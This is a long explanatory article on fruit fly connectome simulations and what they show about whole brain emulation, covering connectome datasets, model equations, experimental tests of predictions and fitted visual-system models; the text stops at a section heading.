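# What fly connectome simulations reveal about emulation as a route to predictable minds

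## What are fly connectome simulations, and when would one count as an emulation?

A fly connectome simulation is a computer model of the nervous system of the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. It is built on a connectome, a map of one real fly's neurons and the synapses that join them. The first connectome of a whole adult fly brain was published in October 2024. Two more, which also cover the nerve cord, followed in June and September 2026. Researchers activate chosen neurons in the simulation and compare the results with what living flies do.

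Fly connectome simulations bear on an older idea, whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software so closely that the software behaves as the brain would. Some people hope that emulation could lead to AI systems built more like human minds and therefore easier to align with human values, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists this hope among the field's motives. Nobody can try emulation on a human brain yet, but a fly brain is small enough to start on.

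### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A typical neuron collects electrical signals from other cells along its branches. When its voltage passes a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down its output fiber. At a synapse, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and acts on receptors in the next cell. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. One synapse or a hundred may connect two neurons, and modelers generally use the number as a rough measure of how strongly one affects the other.

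In fly brains, one release site usually faces several receiving branches. Connectome builders count each pairing as a separate synapse, which affects every count below.

### How a connectome is made

The process destroys the brain. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) dissected the brain and nerve cord out of a female fly, fixed the tissue, stained it with heavy metals and set it in resin. They then cut it into 7,010 slices, each about 45 to 50 nanometers thick, and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. Software aligned the pictures into a three-dimensional image, and a neural network divided that image into cells.

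The automatic tracing sometimes fuses neighboring neurons or cuts a branch off the neuron it belongs to, and people have to find and repair these errors. For this fly, 155 proofreaders put in 38.6 person-years of work over about three and a half years. Another network searched for synapses. In small test blocks that experts marked by hand, 87% of the network's detections were real, and it found 78% of the synapses present.

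Three datasets matter most for the simulations. FlyWire, a female brain named after the online community that proofread it, was published in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024). BANC, from Bates and colleagues, covers a female brain and nerve cord. MaleCNS, the male counterpart, appeared in *Cell* as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). The MaleCNS counts in the table come from the team's 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. The proofreading behind those counts took an estimated 44 person-years.

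| Dataset | Coverage | Published | Neurons | Synapses detected | Synapses with both neurons identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | Female brain | *Nature*, October 2024 | 139,255 | about 130 million | 41.9% (54.5 million) |
| BANC | Female brain and nerve cord | *Nature*, June 2026 | 155,916 | 218 million | 18% (about 39 million) |
| MaleCNS | Male brain and nerve cord | *Cell*, September 2026 | 166,691 | 312 million | 40.1% (about 125 million) |

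The last column matters more than the headline counts, because a simulation can use a synapse only if the map identifies the neurons on both sides. Most of the gaps are on the receiving side. In BANC, 74% of the sending ends belong to an identified neuron, but only 23% of the receiving ends do. Detection also varies by cell type. Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the fly's learning center, average 36.6 outgoing synapses in BANC and around 200 in the FlyWire images, mostly because the detection methods differ. Still, when Bates and colleagues scaled the counts and compared matched cell types across datasets, the counts agreed well. Relative connection strengths therefore seem much more trustworthy than absolute ones.

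FlyWire has more than one version, so models of "the whole brain" differ in size. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* used an earlier snapshot with 127,978 neurons. Most of the cells missing from that snapshot were light receptors in the eyes.

### Why the nerve cord matters

FlyWire stops at the neck. The motor neurons of the legs and wings lie below it, in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. About 1,300 descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the cord, and around 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back. A researcher with a brain-only model can follow a walking command only as far as the neck, and has to supply the rest some other way to make a leg move. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist on the BANC team, compared the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control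 fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

The cord may do more than relay signals from the brain. Bates and colleagues used a simple linear model of the network to estimate how much each neuron influences every other, injecting a steady signal into some neurons and tracking how it spread. The neurons that drive muscles, glands and internal organs were influenced most by sensory neurons in the same body part. Brain regions for learning and navigation had weaker effects, and the team describes their role as supervisory. The estimate doesn't account for whether a connection excites or inhibits, and the team warns that it is no substitute for experiments. But if it is even roughly right, a brain-only simulation lacks many of the loops that produce a fly's movements from moment to moment.

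### From a map to a running model

At its simplest, a connectome is a table of numbers. FlyWire's table has about 139,000 rows and as many columns, and each entry is the number of synapses from one neuron to another. The current snapshot leaves out the weakest connections and has 2.7 million left, so only about one entry in 7,000 is nonzero.

To run the table as a model, a researcher first has to give each number a sign. If neuron $j$ makes $n_{ij}$ synapses onto neuron $i$, the signed synapse count is

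$$w_{ij} = s_j\, n_{ij},$$

where $s_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. So a neuron that receives 30 synapses from an excitatory cell and 12 from an inhibitory one has entries of +30 and −12 in its row.

The researcher then needs a rule for what a neuron does with its input. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) uses one of the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold.

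Modelers have to guess everything else or fit it to data. Electron microscope images show where the synapses are but reveal very little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a cell responds. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same constants, took nearly all of them from earlier fly studies, and left one parameter free, which sets how far a single synapse moves the voltage of the next cell. A model like this is untrained, meaning nobody optimized it to perform a task. The alternative is to let an optimizer adjust the unmeasured values until the model performs some task or matches recorded data. Shiu and colleagues count 734 free parameters in one model fitted this way.

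### Reading the sign from an image

The sign $s_j$ comes from the neurotransmitter. In flies, acetylcholine generally excites and GABA inhibits. Modelers usually treat glutamate as inhibitory too, although it mostly excites in mammalian brains. Human experts cannot reliably tell these chemicals apart in electron microscope images of insect synapses. Laboratory methods can, but they take weeks per cell type and had identified the neurotransmitter for only about 700 of some 7,000 types in the central brain.

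Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network to identify the transmitter at a synapse from its image. They collected neurons whose transmitter other studies had established and cut out a cube of image, 640 nanometers on a side, around each release site. The network learned to sort the cubes into six transmitters. On neurons not used in training, it labeled 87% of individual synapses correctly. The team then gave each neuron the most common label among its synapses, assuming that a neuron releases the same single small-molecule transmitter at all of them. This raised accuracy to 94% per neuron.

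That accuracy is impressive, but a mistake does more damage than a miscounted synapse, because the wrong sign reverses all of a neuron's outputs. If 94% accuracy held across all of FlyWire, more than 8,000 neurons would have the wrong label. Some of those errors wouldn't flip a sign, because they confuse two transmitters that a modeler treats alike. The errors are also concentrated in certain cell types. The network labeled Kenyon cells as dopamine neurons, though they release acetylcholine, and it correctly identified only a third of the known serotonin cell types in FlyWire. Even a correct label would leave some doubt about the sign, which also depends on the receiving cell's receptors, according to *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*.

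### Simulation and emulation

In everyday use, a simulation is any running model of a nervous system, however coarse, but calling one an emulation is a stronger claim. The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008) roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. On their account, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. They borrowed the word from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level operations.

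They give a formal version too. Suppose a brain has a state $x(t)$, receives inputs $I$, and produces outputs $O$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

A model with state $X$ and update rule $F$ simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if $F$ also equals the brain's update rule $f$, up to a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

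The definition is too demanding if applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference between model and brain grows until the two no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated fly would then have to behave as the original might have, but it would not have to turn left at the same instant.

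Zanichelli and colleagues keep this definition and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the structure and workings of the writer's brain.

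A fly connectome supplies part of $f$, namely which neurons affect which, but not other parts, such as how quickly each cell responds or how its synapses change with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the connections, the share of neurons covered, and plasticity, the capacity of synapses to change. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. The model of Shiu and colleagues just passes, with 127,400 of about 139,000 neurons. But its synapses never change, and it has no neuromodulation, the chemical signaling that alters how neurons respond when an animal is hungry or aroused. It therefore sits at the "pure simulation" end of the scales for plasticity and neuromodulation. The model keeps the biological identity of its parts, as an emulation must, but does not yet reproduce how those parts work.

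A model could pass such a checklist and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness separately, as something to measure by comparing the model with the animal. That comparison also has to specify which aspects of the fly the model should reproduce, since a model could get a fly's feeding right and the activity of most of its neurons wrong.

### Two meanings of "predictable"

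People who hope that emulation will give us predictable minds may want a model that predicts what the animal will do. For example, when simulated sugar reaches the model's taste neurons, the model should activate the muscles that a real fly would use. Or they may want a model that people can predict, meaning that someone who has studied it can say what it will do in a new situation, and why, before running it.

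Emulating a brain does not by itself explain how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation should require little understanding of the whole brain. It requires a database of the parts and the local rules by which they affect each other, and the behavior emerges from these. They see this as an advantage, since nobody has to understand the mind before copying it. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to predict what a mind will do, because a perfect emulation of a fly could be as hard to understand as the fly.

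Owners of an emulation could still copy it and run the copy first to see what it does, which isn't possible with the animal. This would help them predict how the emulation will behave, but only in situations someone thought to test, and chaos limits the predictions even there. Conversely, a model simple enough for anyone to follow may predict the animal's behavior poorly.

### Why start with a fly

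Flies of the same species have very similar brains. This matters because the mapped fly is dead, so researchers have to test their predictions on other flies. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which compares FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another female's brain. The numbers of cells per type and the strong connections largely agreed. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the neurons in the male to cell types in previous maps.

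Geneticists have also bred fly lines in which only one or a few chosen cell types make a light-sensitive protein. In a technique called optogenetics, researchers use light to switch those neurons on or off and watch what the fly does. This lets them test a model's prediction about a single cell type in living flies, as Shiu and colleagues did for 106 cell types. No mammal has both these genetic tools and a whole-brain connectome, because the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex.

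The similarity has limits. Connections in the fly's learning center vary a great deal from one animal to the next, and some of its wiring looks nearly random. Individual flies also have their own habits. Before dissecting the BANC fly, Bates and colleagues let it walk in a Y-shaped maze for two hours. It turned right in 70% of 582 choices, a stronger bias than in about 97% of the flies they tested. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulating a typical member of a species from emulating one particular brain. Only a model of this particular fly would have to reproduce its bias toward turning right.

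## How well does wiring alone predict which neurons drive a behavior?

Because individual flies differ in their habits, the fair tests for a model built from one dead fly are behaviors that nearly all flies perform in the same way. Shiu and colleagues chose two such behaviors. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the jointed mouthpart it eats with, and a fly whose antennae are disturbed wipes them with its front legs. Both behaviors are close to reflexes, and earlier experiments had identified many of the neurons involved. Feeding is especially convenient because its whole circuit, from the taste neurons to the motor neurons of the proboscis, lies in the head, so the model's lack of a nerve cord doesn't matter.

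The team switched on sensory neurons in the model and recorded which other neurons fired. They then activated or silenced those neurons one at a time and compared the results with what living flies do.

### The equations

Each of the model's 127,400 neurons has two quantities that change over time: its voltage $v_i$, and its synaptic input $g_i$, also in millivolts. Between spikes they follow

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}.$$

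According to the first equation, the voltage drifts toward $V_{\text{rest}} + g_i$, so a neuron without input returns to rest. The second makes the input itself fade. When neuron $j$ fires, the input to neuron $i$ jumps after a short delay:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + W\, w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the signed synapse count and $W$ is the number of millivolts that each synapse contributes. If the voltage reaches the threshold, the neuron fires, drops back to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

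| Constant | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting and reset voltage | −52 mV |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant, $T$ | 20 ms |
| Synaptic time constant, $\tau$ | 5 ms |
| Delay from spike to effect | 1.8 ms |
| Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms |
| Contribution per synapse, $W$ (the free parameter) | 0.275 mV |

The model brain is silent until stimulated, because none of its neurons fire on their own. The team stimulated chosen neurons with random spikes at a set average rate and ran each experiment 30 times, simulating one second each time.

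A worked example shows how hard it is to make a silent neuron fire. Suppose a single spike raises its input by an amount $G$. The input fades faster than the voltage can climb, and solving the two equations gives

$$v(t) - V_{\text{rest}} = \frac{G}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right),$$

with $t$ in milliseconds. The voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at only 0.16 of $G$. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so $G$ has to be about 44 mV, and at 0.275 mV each that takes roughly 160 synapses. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, give the same figure for a brain and nerve cord with these parameters.

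Few connections are nearly that large. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which adapts the model to a brain-inspired chip, counts about 50 million synapses in 15 million connections, an average of a little over three per connection. One spike through three synapses changes the next cell's voltage by about 0.13 mV. A neuron in the model therefore fires only if many cells excite it at nearly the same time, or if a strongly connected one keeps firing. An input firing steadily at 100 spikes per second (100 Hz) needs about 50 synapses to make the next cell fire, rather than 160, because each spike arrives before the effect of the last has worn off.

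This helps keep activity from spreading everywhere. When the team stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons at 10 Hz, 45 neurons in the whole brain responded. At 200 Hz, 455 did, still less than half a percent of the brain's neurons.

### Setting the one free parameter

The main readout in the feeding tests is a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues chose $W$ so that stimulating the sugar neurons at 100 Hz would produce about 80% of MN9's maximum firing. Sugar driving MN9 in the model is therefore weak evidence that the model is right. But they did not tune the model to match the neurons between the sugar neurons and MN9, the responses to other tastes, or anything about grooming.

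Lowering $W$ by 30% reduced the accuracy of the model's predictions from 91% to 85%, and raising it by 30% reduced accuracy to 88%. That seems reassuringly stable, although the researchers adjusted the strength of the sensory stimulation to compensate. However, at the lower value, the water-sensing neurons largely lost their ability to activate MN9.

Other modelers have set $W$ much further from 0.275 mV. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, used 0.18 mV for the MaleCNS connectome. A smaller value makes sense there because that dataset has more than twice as many usable synapses as FlyWire. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) describes a closely related model of the visual system with $W$ at 1.5 mV, more than five times the original. Although one free parameter is very few for a model of this size, researchers can't treat it as a measured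 property of the fly brain if they need to choose it again for each new circuit.

### From sugar to the proboscis

With the sugar neurons firing at 100 Hz, MN9 fired in every run. To test whether this depended on the connectome, the team shuffled the connection weights across the brain, keeping the same distribution of strong and weak ones. MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions.

The comparison favors the real brain a little over the shuffled ones, because the team picked $W$ to suit the real one. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, proves that this kind of tuning can create a false advantage. If two wirings perform equally well on average across all possible parameter values, and a researcher keeps only the values at which the first works, the first will tend to look better. In a model of the fly's learning center, Liu found that one set of real connections was 0.09 more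 accurate than a shuffled set when the parameters were chosen in the usual way, but 0.09 less accurate when the parameters also had to agree with independent data. Other conclusions, including the importance of the real wiring in the fly's internal compass, held up however the parameters were chosen.

A gap of 100% against 1% is so large that tuning probably doesn't explain all of it. The bigger limitation is that a complete shuffle destroys almost all of the wiring's structure, so it can't show how much of that detail the reflex needs. Muñoz Arias tried gentler shuffles on the two connectomes that include a nerve cord. MN9 didn't fire when he rewired neurons within broad classes, and it barely fired when he kept every connection but shuffled the synapse counts among each neuron's outputs. When he swapped connections only between cells of the same type, MN9 fired at least about as fast as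 before. In the model, then, this reflex depends on which cell types connect and how strongly, but it doesn't seem to depend on each cell's exact partners.

Shiu and colleagues also tested the neurons between the sugar neurons and MN9. They stimulated each of the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar, one at a time, and then silenced each one while the sugar neurons were active. The model predicted that 47 of these neurons could drive MN9, and that 14 of the 47 were also required, meaning that MN9's firing fell by at least a fifth without them. Silencing a neuron usually had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak. With a strong signal, other routes could make up for the loss.

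Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could activate MN9. Five of the ten are also necessary for the response in living flies. The model did worse at predicting which types are necessary. Only three of the five passed the team's cutoff, and a fourth had a real but smaller effect. Although the experiments came before the model, they are still a fair test because the team had not fitted the model to them.

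### Bitter, water and an unexpected taste

Researchers already knew that flies stop extending the proboscis to sugar if they also taste something bitter, and adding bitter input to the model reduced MN9's firing, as expected. But the model's prediction about a less familiar group of taste neurons, the Ir94e neurons, contradicted what researchers had believed.

Ir94e neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, among other things, and an earlier study had suggested that they attract flies to it. In the model they inhibited MN9 instead, though less than bitter neurons did. Strong bitter input abolished the response to strong sugar, but strong Ir94e input did not. When the team used light to activate each group of neurons in living flies, both groups suppressed proboscis extension to a weak sugar solution. With a solution twenty times as concentrated, only the bitter neurons still blocked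 the response. This is probably the best single result in the paper, because the model predicted both the unexpected inhibition and its relative weakness before anyone had tested them.

The result depends on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When the team made it excitatory, the inhibition from both bitter and Ir94e neurons disappeared.

The results for water were more mixed. At matched levels of MN9 firing, the sugar neurons activated 377 neurons in the model and the water neurons activated 391, with 250 in common. In thirsty flies, the team silenced six cell types that the model predicted were necessary for responding to water, and five of them were. They also silenced five that the model predicted were unnecessary, and four of those made no difference. The large overlap between the two pathways suggested that sugar-sensing neurons might also contribute to drinking, which nobody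 had shown. When the team silenced the sugar neurons, flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to water.

### Antennal grooming

The grooming test used the same parameters on a separate circuit. The team stimulated 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae and looked for cells that could activate aDN1, a descending neuron that triggers grooming. Apart from aDN1 itself, only four neurons could activate it, two of them very weakly. The two strong ones, aBN1 and aDN2, were already known members of the grooming circuit. The model also correctly predicted that one group of antennal neurons would barely activate aBN1, even though they connect to it directly.

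Narrowing 127,400 neurons to a handful of candidates, most of them correct, is very useful to a biologist planning experiments. But the success is limited, because the researchers specified where the signal starts and ends and used the model to find the cells in between.

### How good is 91%?

Overall, 91% of 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. Most of the 164 come from one large screen, which is worth looking at separately.

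For this screen, Shiu and colleagues tested 106 cell types from the feeding region of the brain, whether or not they had a known link to feeding. They activated each type with light in ten flies and watched for movement of the rostrum. The people scoring the flies didn't know which cell type was being activated. In the model, they stimulated the same cell types at 50 Hz and counted any firing of MN9 as a prediction that the rostrum would move.

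| | Rostrum moved in flies | Rostrum did not move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model was right about 101 of 106 cell types, an accuracy of 95%. But most neurons in this region have nothing to do with lifting the rostrum, so someone who guessed "no" for every cell type would be right about 92 of them, or 87%.

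The other numbers in the table are more informative. Of the 11 cell types the model picked, 10 were correct, while picking 11 at random would find one or two. So the model clearly beats chance at identifying which neurons drive the behavior, and a biologist should take its positive predictions seriously. But it found only 10 of the 14 real drivers (71%), and with so few drivers in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

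Many of the correct negatives were also easy. Stimulating an inhibitory neuron in a silent brain can't make any other neuron fire, so the model predicts "no movement" for every inhibitory cell type, regardless of its connections. Across FlyWire, about 38% of neurons have labels that the model treats as inhibitory. If the screened cell types have a similar mix, about 40 of the 106 predictions didn't depend on the wiring.

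The score also depends on the stimulation rate and on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. At 10 Hz the model identified only six cell types, and at 200 Hz it added five false positives. Treating glutamate as excitatory raised the false positive rate from 1% to 16%.

Without the screen, 84% of the remaining predictions were correct. If all 106 screen results are among the 164 predictions, that is about 49 of 58. This is arguably the better summary of how the model does on questions where the answer isn't usually "no", though researchers chose many of those questions because they already knew the circuit.

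Eon Systems, a company that employs Philip Shiu, has since connected the model to a simulated fly body. According to a publicity text republished by Human Progress, the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The text doesn't explain where the number comes from. The most likely source is the screen, whose accuracy it matches, but the paper also reports that 95% of predictions stayed the same when the team made synapses 30% stronger. If the screen is the source, "motor behavior" means whether one segment of a fly's mouthpart moves when a researcher activates one cell type.

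Eon's Michael Andregg has also cited "91% behavior accuracy", the same as the paper's overall figure. The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behavior, could not work out what that phrase meant. Neither number measures how much of a fly's behavior the model reproduces.

### Can other people get the same results?

The basic calculation is easy to repeat. Muñoz Arias wrote separate software for the FlyWire model and, with the sugar neurons at 100 Hz, got an MN9 rate of 66.5 Hz, close to the published 67.0 Hz.

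Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, had more trouble reproducing the original results with a modified version of the model. Asis, an independent researcher, removed every connection with fewer than five synapses and reversed the sign of 44 neurons in the smell system. Of the 13 results he then checked, eight were reproduced fully, three partly, and two failed. He also tried five of the checks on the model as Shiu's team had released it, and four passed. The fifth narrowly failed, over a dip in one motor neuron's firing rate.

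Using this model with $W$ at 0.39 mV, Christie and colleagues reported in 2026 that sugar input activates around 200 of the 307 dopamine neurons that signal reward. Asis tried several values of $W$ up to 0.39 mV and never activated more than 17. He suspects the simulations differ in some setting that the 2026 paper doesn't specify, such as how weak connections are treated. Whatever the cause, predictions about neurons far from the senses seem much more fragile than predictions about MN9.

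### Why the model missed Phantom and Usnea

Shiu and colleagues name three cell types that the model got wrong in the screen: Phantom, Tentacular and Usnea. Phantom and Tentacular are inhibitory, and Phantom shows why inhibition causes errors in the model.

Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis. Phantom inhibits Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, which excites MN9. If Scapula is normally active, it suppresses Roundup, and Phantom can release Roundup by silencing Scapula. The team suggests this explanation but hasn't tested it. It can't happen in the model because Scapula is never active to begin with, so Phantom only pushes Scapula's voltage a bit further below threshold, which has no effect on Roundup.

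This error is systematic, and more accurate synapse counts wouldn't fix it. Any circuit that works by lifting inhibition will fail in a simulated brain with no baseline activity, unless the researcher stimulates the inhibited neurons at the same time. The model could handle bitter taste because the sugar neurons were already driving the circuit that the bitter neurons had to suppress.

The model fails on Usnea for a different reason. Activating or silencing it strongly affects feeding in living flies but has almost no effect in the model. The team suspected that Usnea works by releasing neuropeptides, small signaling proteins that can act on cells more slowly and over longer distances than ordinary neurotransmitters. To test this, they reduced the activity of *Amontillado*, a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea alone. The flies then behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.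 So Usnea apparently depends on a form of signaling that the model leaves out and that synapse counts don't measure.

### Stopping a walking fly

In a companion study, *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024) used the same model to study how a walking fly stops, a less reflex-like behavior. They activated neurons in living flies and found three types that cause halting, which they call Foxglove, Bluebell and Brake.

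The researchers activated Bluebell or Foxglove together with P9, a neuron that makes a fly walk forward and turn. The flies mostly stopped with Bluebell, while with Foxglove they stopped moving forward but kept pivoting on the spot. The team repeated the experiment in the model to find out why. In the model, Bluebell suppressed most of the descending neurons that P9 had activated, while Foxglove suppressed only one, called oDN1. This suggested that oDN1 drives forward movement but not turning. A similar comparison with BPN, a neuron for walking straight ahead, pointed to another descending neuron, BDN2.

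They then bred flies in which they could control oDN1 and BDN2 separately. Activating either one made stationary flies start walking, as the model had suggested. Silencing BDN2 slowed flies down, but silencing oDN1 made no clear difference, perhaps because other neurons can compensate. The review *Connectomes* treats the study as a case where a wiring diagram led to new hypotheses, whereas other work on movement has more often used wiring diagrams to explain known mechanisms. That seems right, but the researchers also relied on a great deal of experimental data. They knew how the flies behaved before they ran the simulation, and they used it to decide which neurons to examine next.

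The model's clearest failure was with the Brake neurons. In living flies, activating them stops every kind of walking the team tested, but in the model it only weakly inhibited BDN2 and left many of BPN's other targets active, which would predict a much milder effect. The difference arises because Brake neurons also act below the neck, in the nerve cord, where they stiffen the joints of legs that are on the ground. Sapkal and colleagues confirmed this in decapitated flies, which will still walk backward if researchers activate the right descending neuron. When the team also activated Brake, the flies stayed still.

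### What the tests leave open

These predictions all concern which neurons matter. Shiu and colleagues say that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and they prefer to interpret broad differences, such as MN9 firing less as bitter input increases. Their experiments couldn't have checked the rates closely, because they either scored whether a fly's proboscis moved or used calcium imaging, which tracks neural activity through changes in fluorescence and is too slow to show individual spikes. They also warn that the model may get precise timing wrong, which isn't surprising, since every cell in it responds at the same speed.

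The model also did not have to choose between actions. A real fly's response to sugar depends on how hungry it is, and the team dried out their flies for three hours before the water-silencing tests to make them thirsty. The model has no hunger or thirst. Sapkal and colleagues found that sugar activates Foxglove more strongly in starved flies than in fed ones. No setting in the model represents this difference, except perhaps the strength of the sugar input, which a researcher would have to raise by hand.

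The flies in the feeding tests were also fixed to glass slides, and the simulated brain has no body, so nothing it does can change what it senses next. Bluebell suggests that such tests may miss part of what a neuron does. Sugar activated it only weakly in both the model and tethered flies, so the model was right by that test. But when Sapkal and colleagues silenced Bluebell in flies that could walk around and find food, the flies made shorter stops and moved faster near the food. The team thinks that finding food puts a walking fly into a different state, which neither the model nor the tethered flies could enter.

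## What do models predict once their unknown parameters are fitted?

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same speed, which does little harm when predicting whether sugar makes a fly extend its proboscis but matters more in vision. To tell which way an edge is moving, a fly has to compare the light at one point with the light at a neighboring point a moment earlier, so some signals have to arrive later than others. In the untrained visual model in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, most of the fly's main motion detectors, called T4 and T5, hardly fired. The team suspects this happened because its test images were stationary bars, and that may be the whole explanation. But a modeler who wants to simulate motion vision still needs a value for each cell's speed.

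One option is to keep the measured wiring and use an optimizer to search for the missing values. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the circuits that detect motion in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. This is the model with 734 free parameters that Shiu and colleagues contrasted with their own.

### Building the model

The fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, each with a column of neurons behind it that is much like its neighbors. Lappalainen and colleagues used two partial reconstructions of the optic lobe, the visual part of the brain, to estimate how many synapses each cell type makes onto every other type at each relative position. Because the columns are so similar, they could repeat this pattern across 721 columns to build a model with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections.

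Many neurons in the early visual system don't spike, so the model has no spikes either. Each neuron has a voltage $V_i$ that follows

$$\tau_{t}\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V^{\text{rest}}_{t} + \sum_j \alpha_{ts}\, w_{ij}\,[V_j]_+ + e_i.$$

Here $t$ and $s$ are the cell types of neurons $i$ and $j$. The input from light, $e_i$, is zero except in the photoreceptors. The brackets mean that a neuron affects others only when its voltage is above zero. As before, $w_{ij}$ is the signed synapse count, though this team took most of the signs from data on which genes each cell type expresses.

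The optimizer fits 734 values: a time constant $\tau_t$ and a resting voltage $V^{\text{rest}}_t$ for each of 65 cell types, and a strength per synapse $\alpha_{ts}$ for each of the 604 pairs of types that connect. (There are 65 types rather than 64 because one very large cell type counts as two.) The strength of a connection from one type onto another is proportional to its number of synapses, but five synapses between one pair of types can be stronger than ten between another pair.

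Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many values they would have had to find under weaker assumptions:

| Assumption added at each step | Values left to find |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Every column is alike | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no farther than five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 type-to-type connections in the connectome exist | 55,185 |
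| Strength is proportional to synapse count | 734 |

The largest reduction in unknown parameters comes from the optic lobe's repeating structure, before the list of connections is used. A model of the fly's learning center couldn't rely on such repetition, because some of the wiring there looks nearly random.

### Training it to see motion

The team trained the model on 23 sequences from the animated film *Sintel*. The film is computer-generated, so the true motion at every point in each frame is available. The team converted the frames to grayscale images with one pixel per column and fed them to the model's photoreceptors. A second, smaller network, the decoder, estimated the motion from the activity of the model's later cell types.

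The decoder received the activity at a single instant, so the fly model itself had to compare past and present frames to detect motion. At each step of training, the software calculated how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusted all the parameters slightly to reduce it. A separate penalty discouraged settings that left neurons silent or made their activity grow uncontrollably. After about 250,000 steps, the models could handle new clips.

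The team never trained the model on recordings from a fly's neurons, so they could use existing recordings to test it. They trained 50 models on the same wiring and task, picked the ten with the lowest task error, and compared them with the results of 26 earlier studies.

### What the fitted models got right

Earlier experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly when light gets brighter or darker. The ensemble's median prediction was right for all 32. The single best model was right for 30, and guessing would get about 16 right.

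T4 and T5 neurons each have four subtypes, one for each of four directions of motion. The ensemble correctly predicted that T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark ones. It also correctly predicted that the nine cell types that feed into them have no preferred direction. Because the decoder couldn't detect motion, some cells in the model had to become sensitive to direction during training, but the team didn't specify which ones.

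The fitted model also suggests how these cells work. T4c, the subtype that prefers upward motion, gets fast excitation from the center of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from above. An edge moving up reaches the center first, so T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down reaches the inhibitory inputs first, and their delayed signal cancels the excitation. The model matches electrical recordings from real T4 cells, which also show fast excitation and delayed inhibition, and a weakened response to motion in the opposite direction rather than a boosted response to motion in the preferred one.

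Some predictions were wrong. When the team simulated a brief flash over a single facet, the best group of models predicted the wrong response for the cell type Tm4, one of the main inputs to T5.

### What training added

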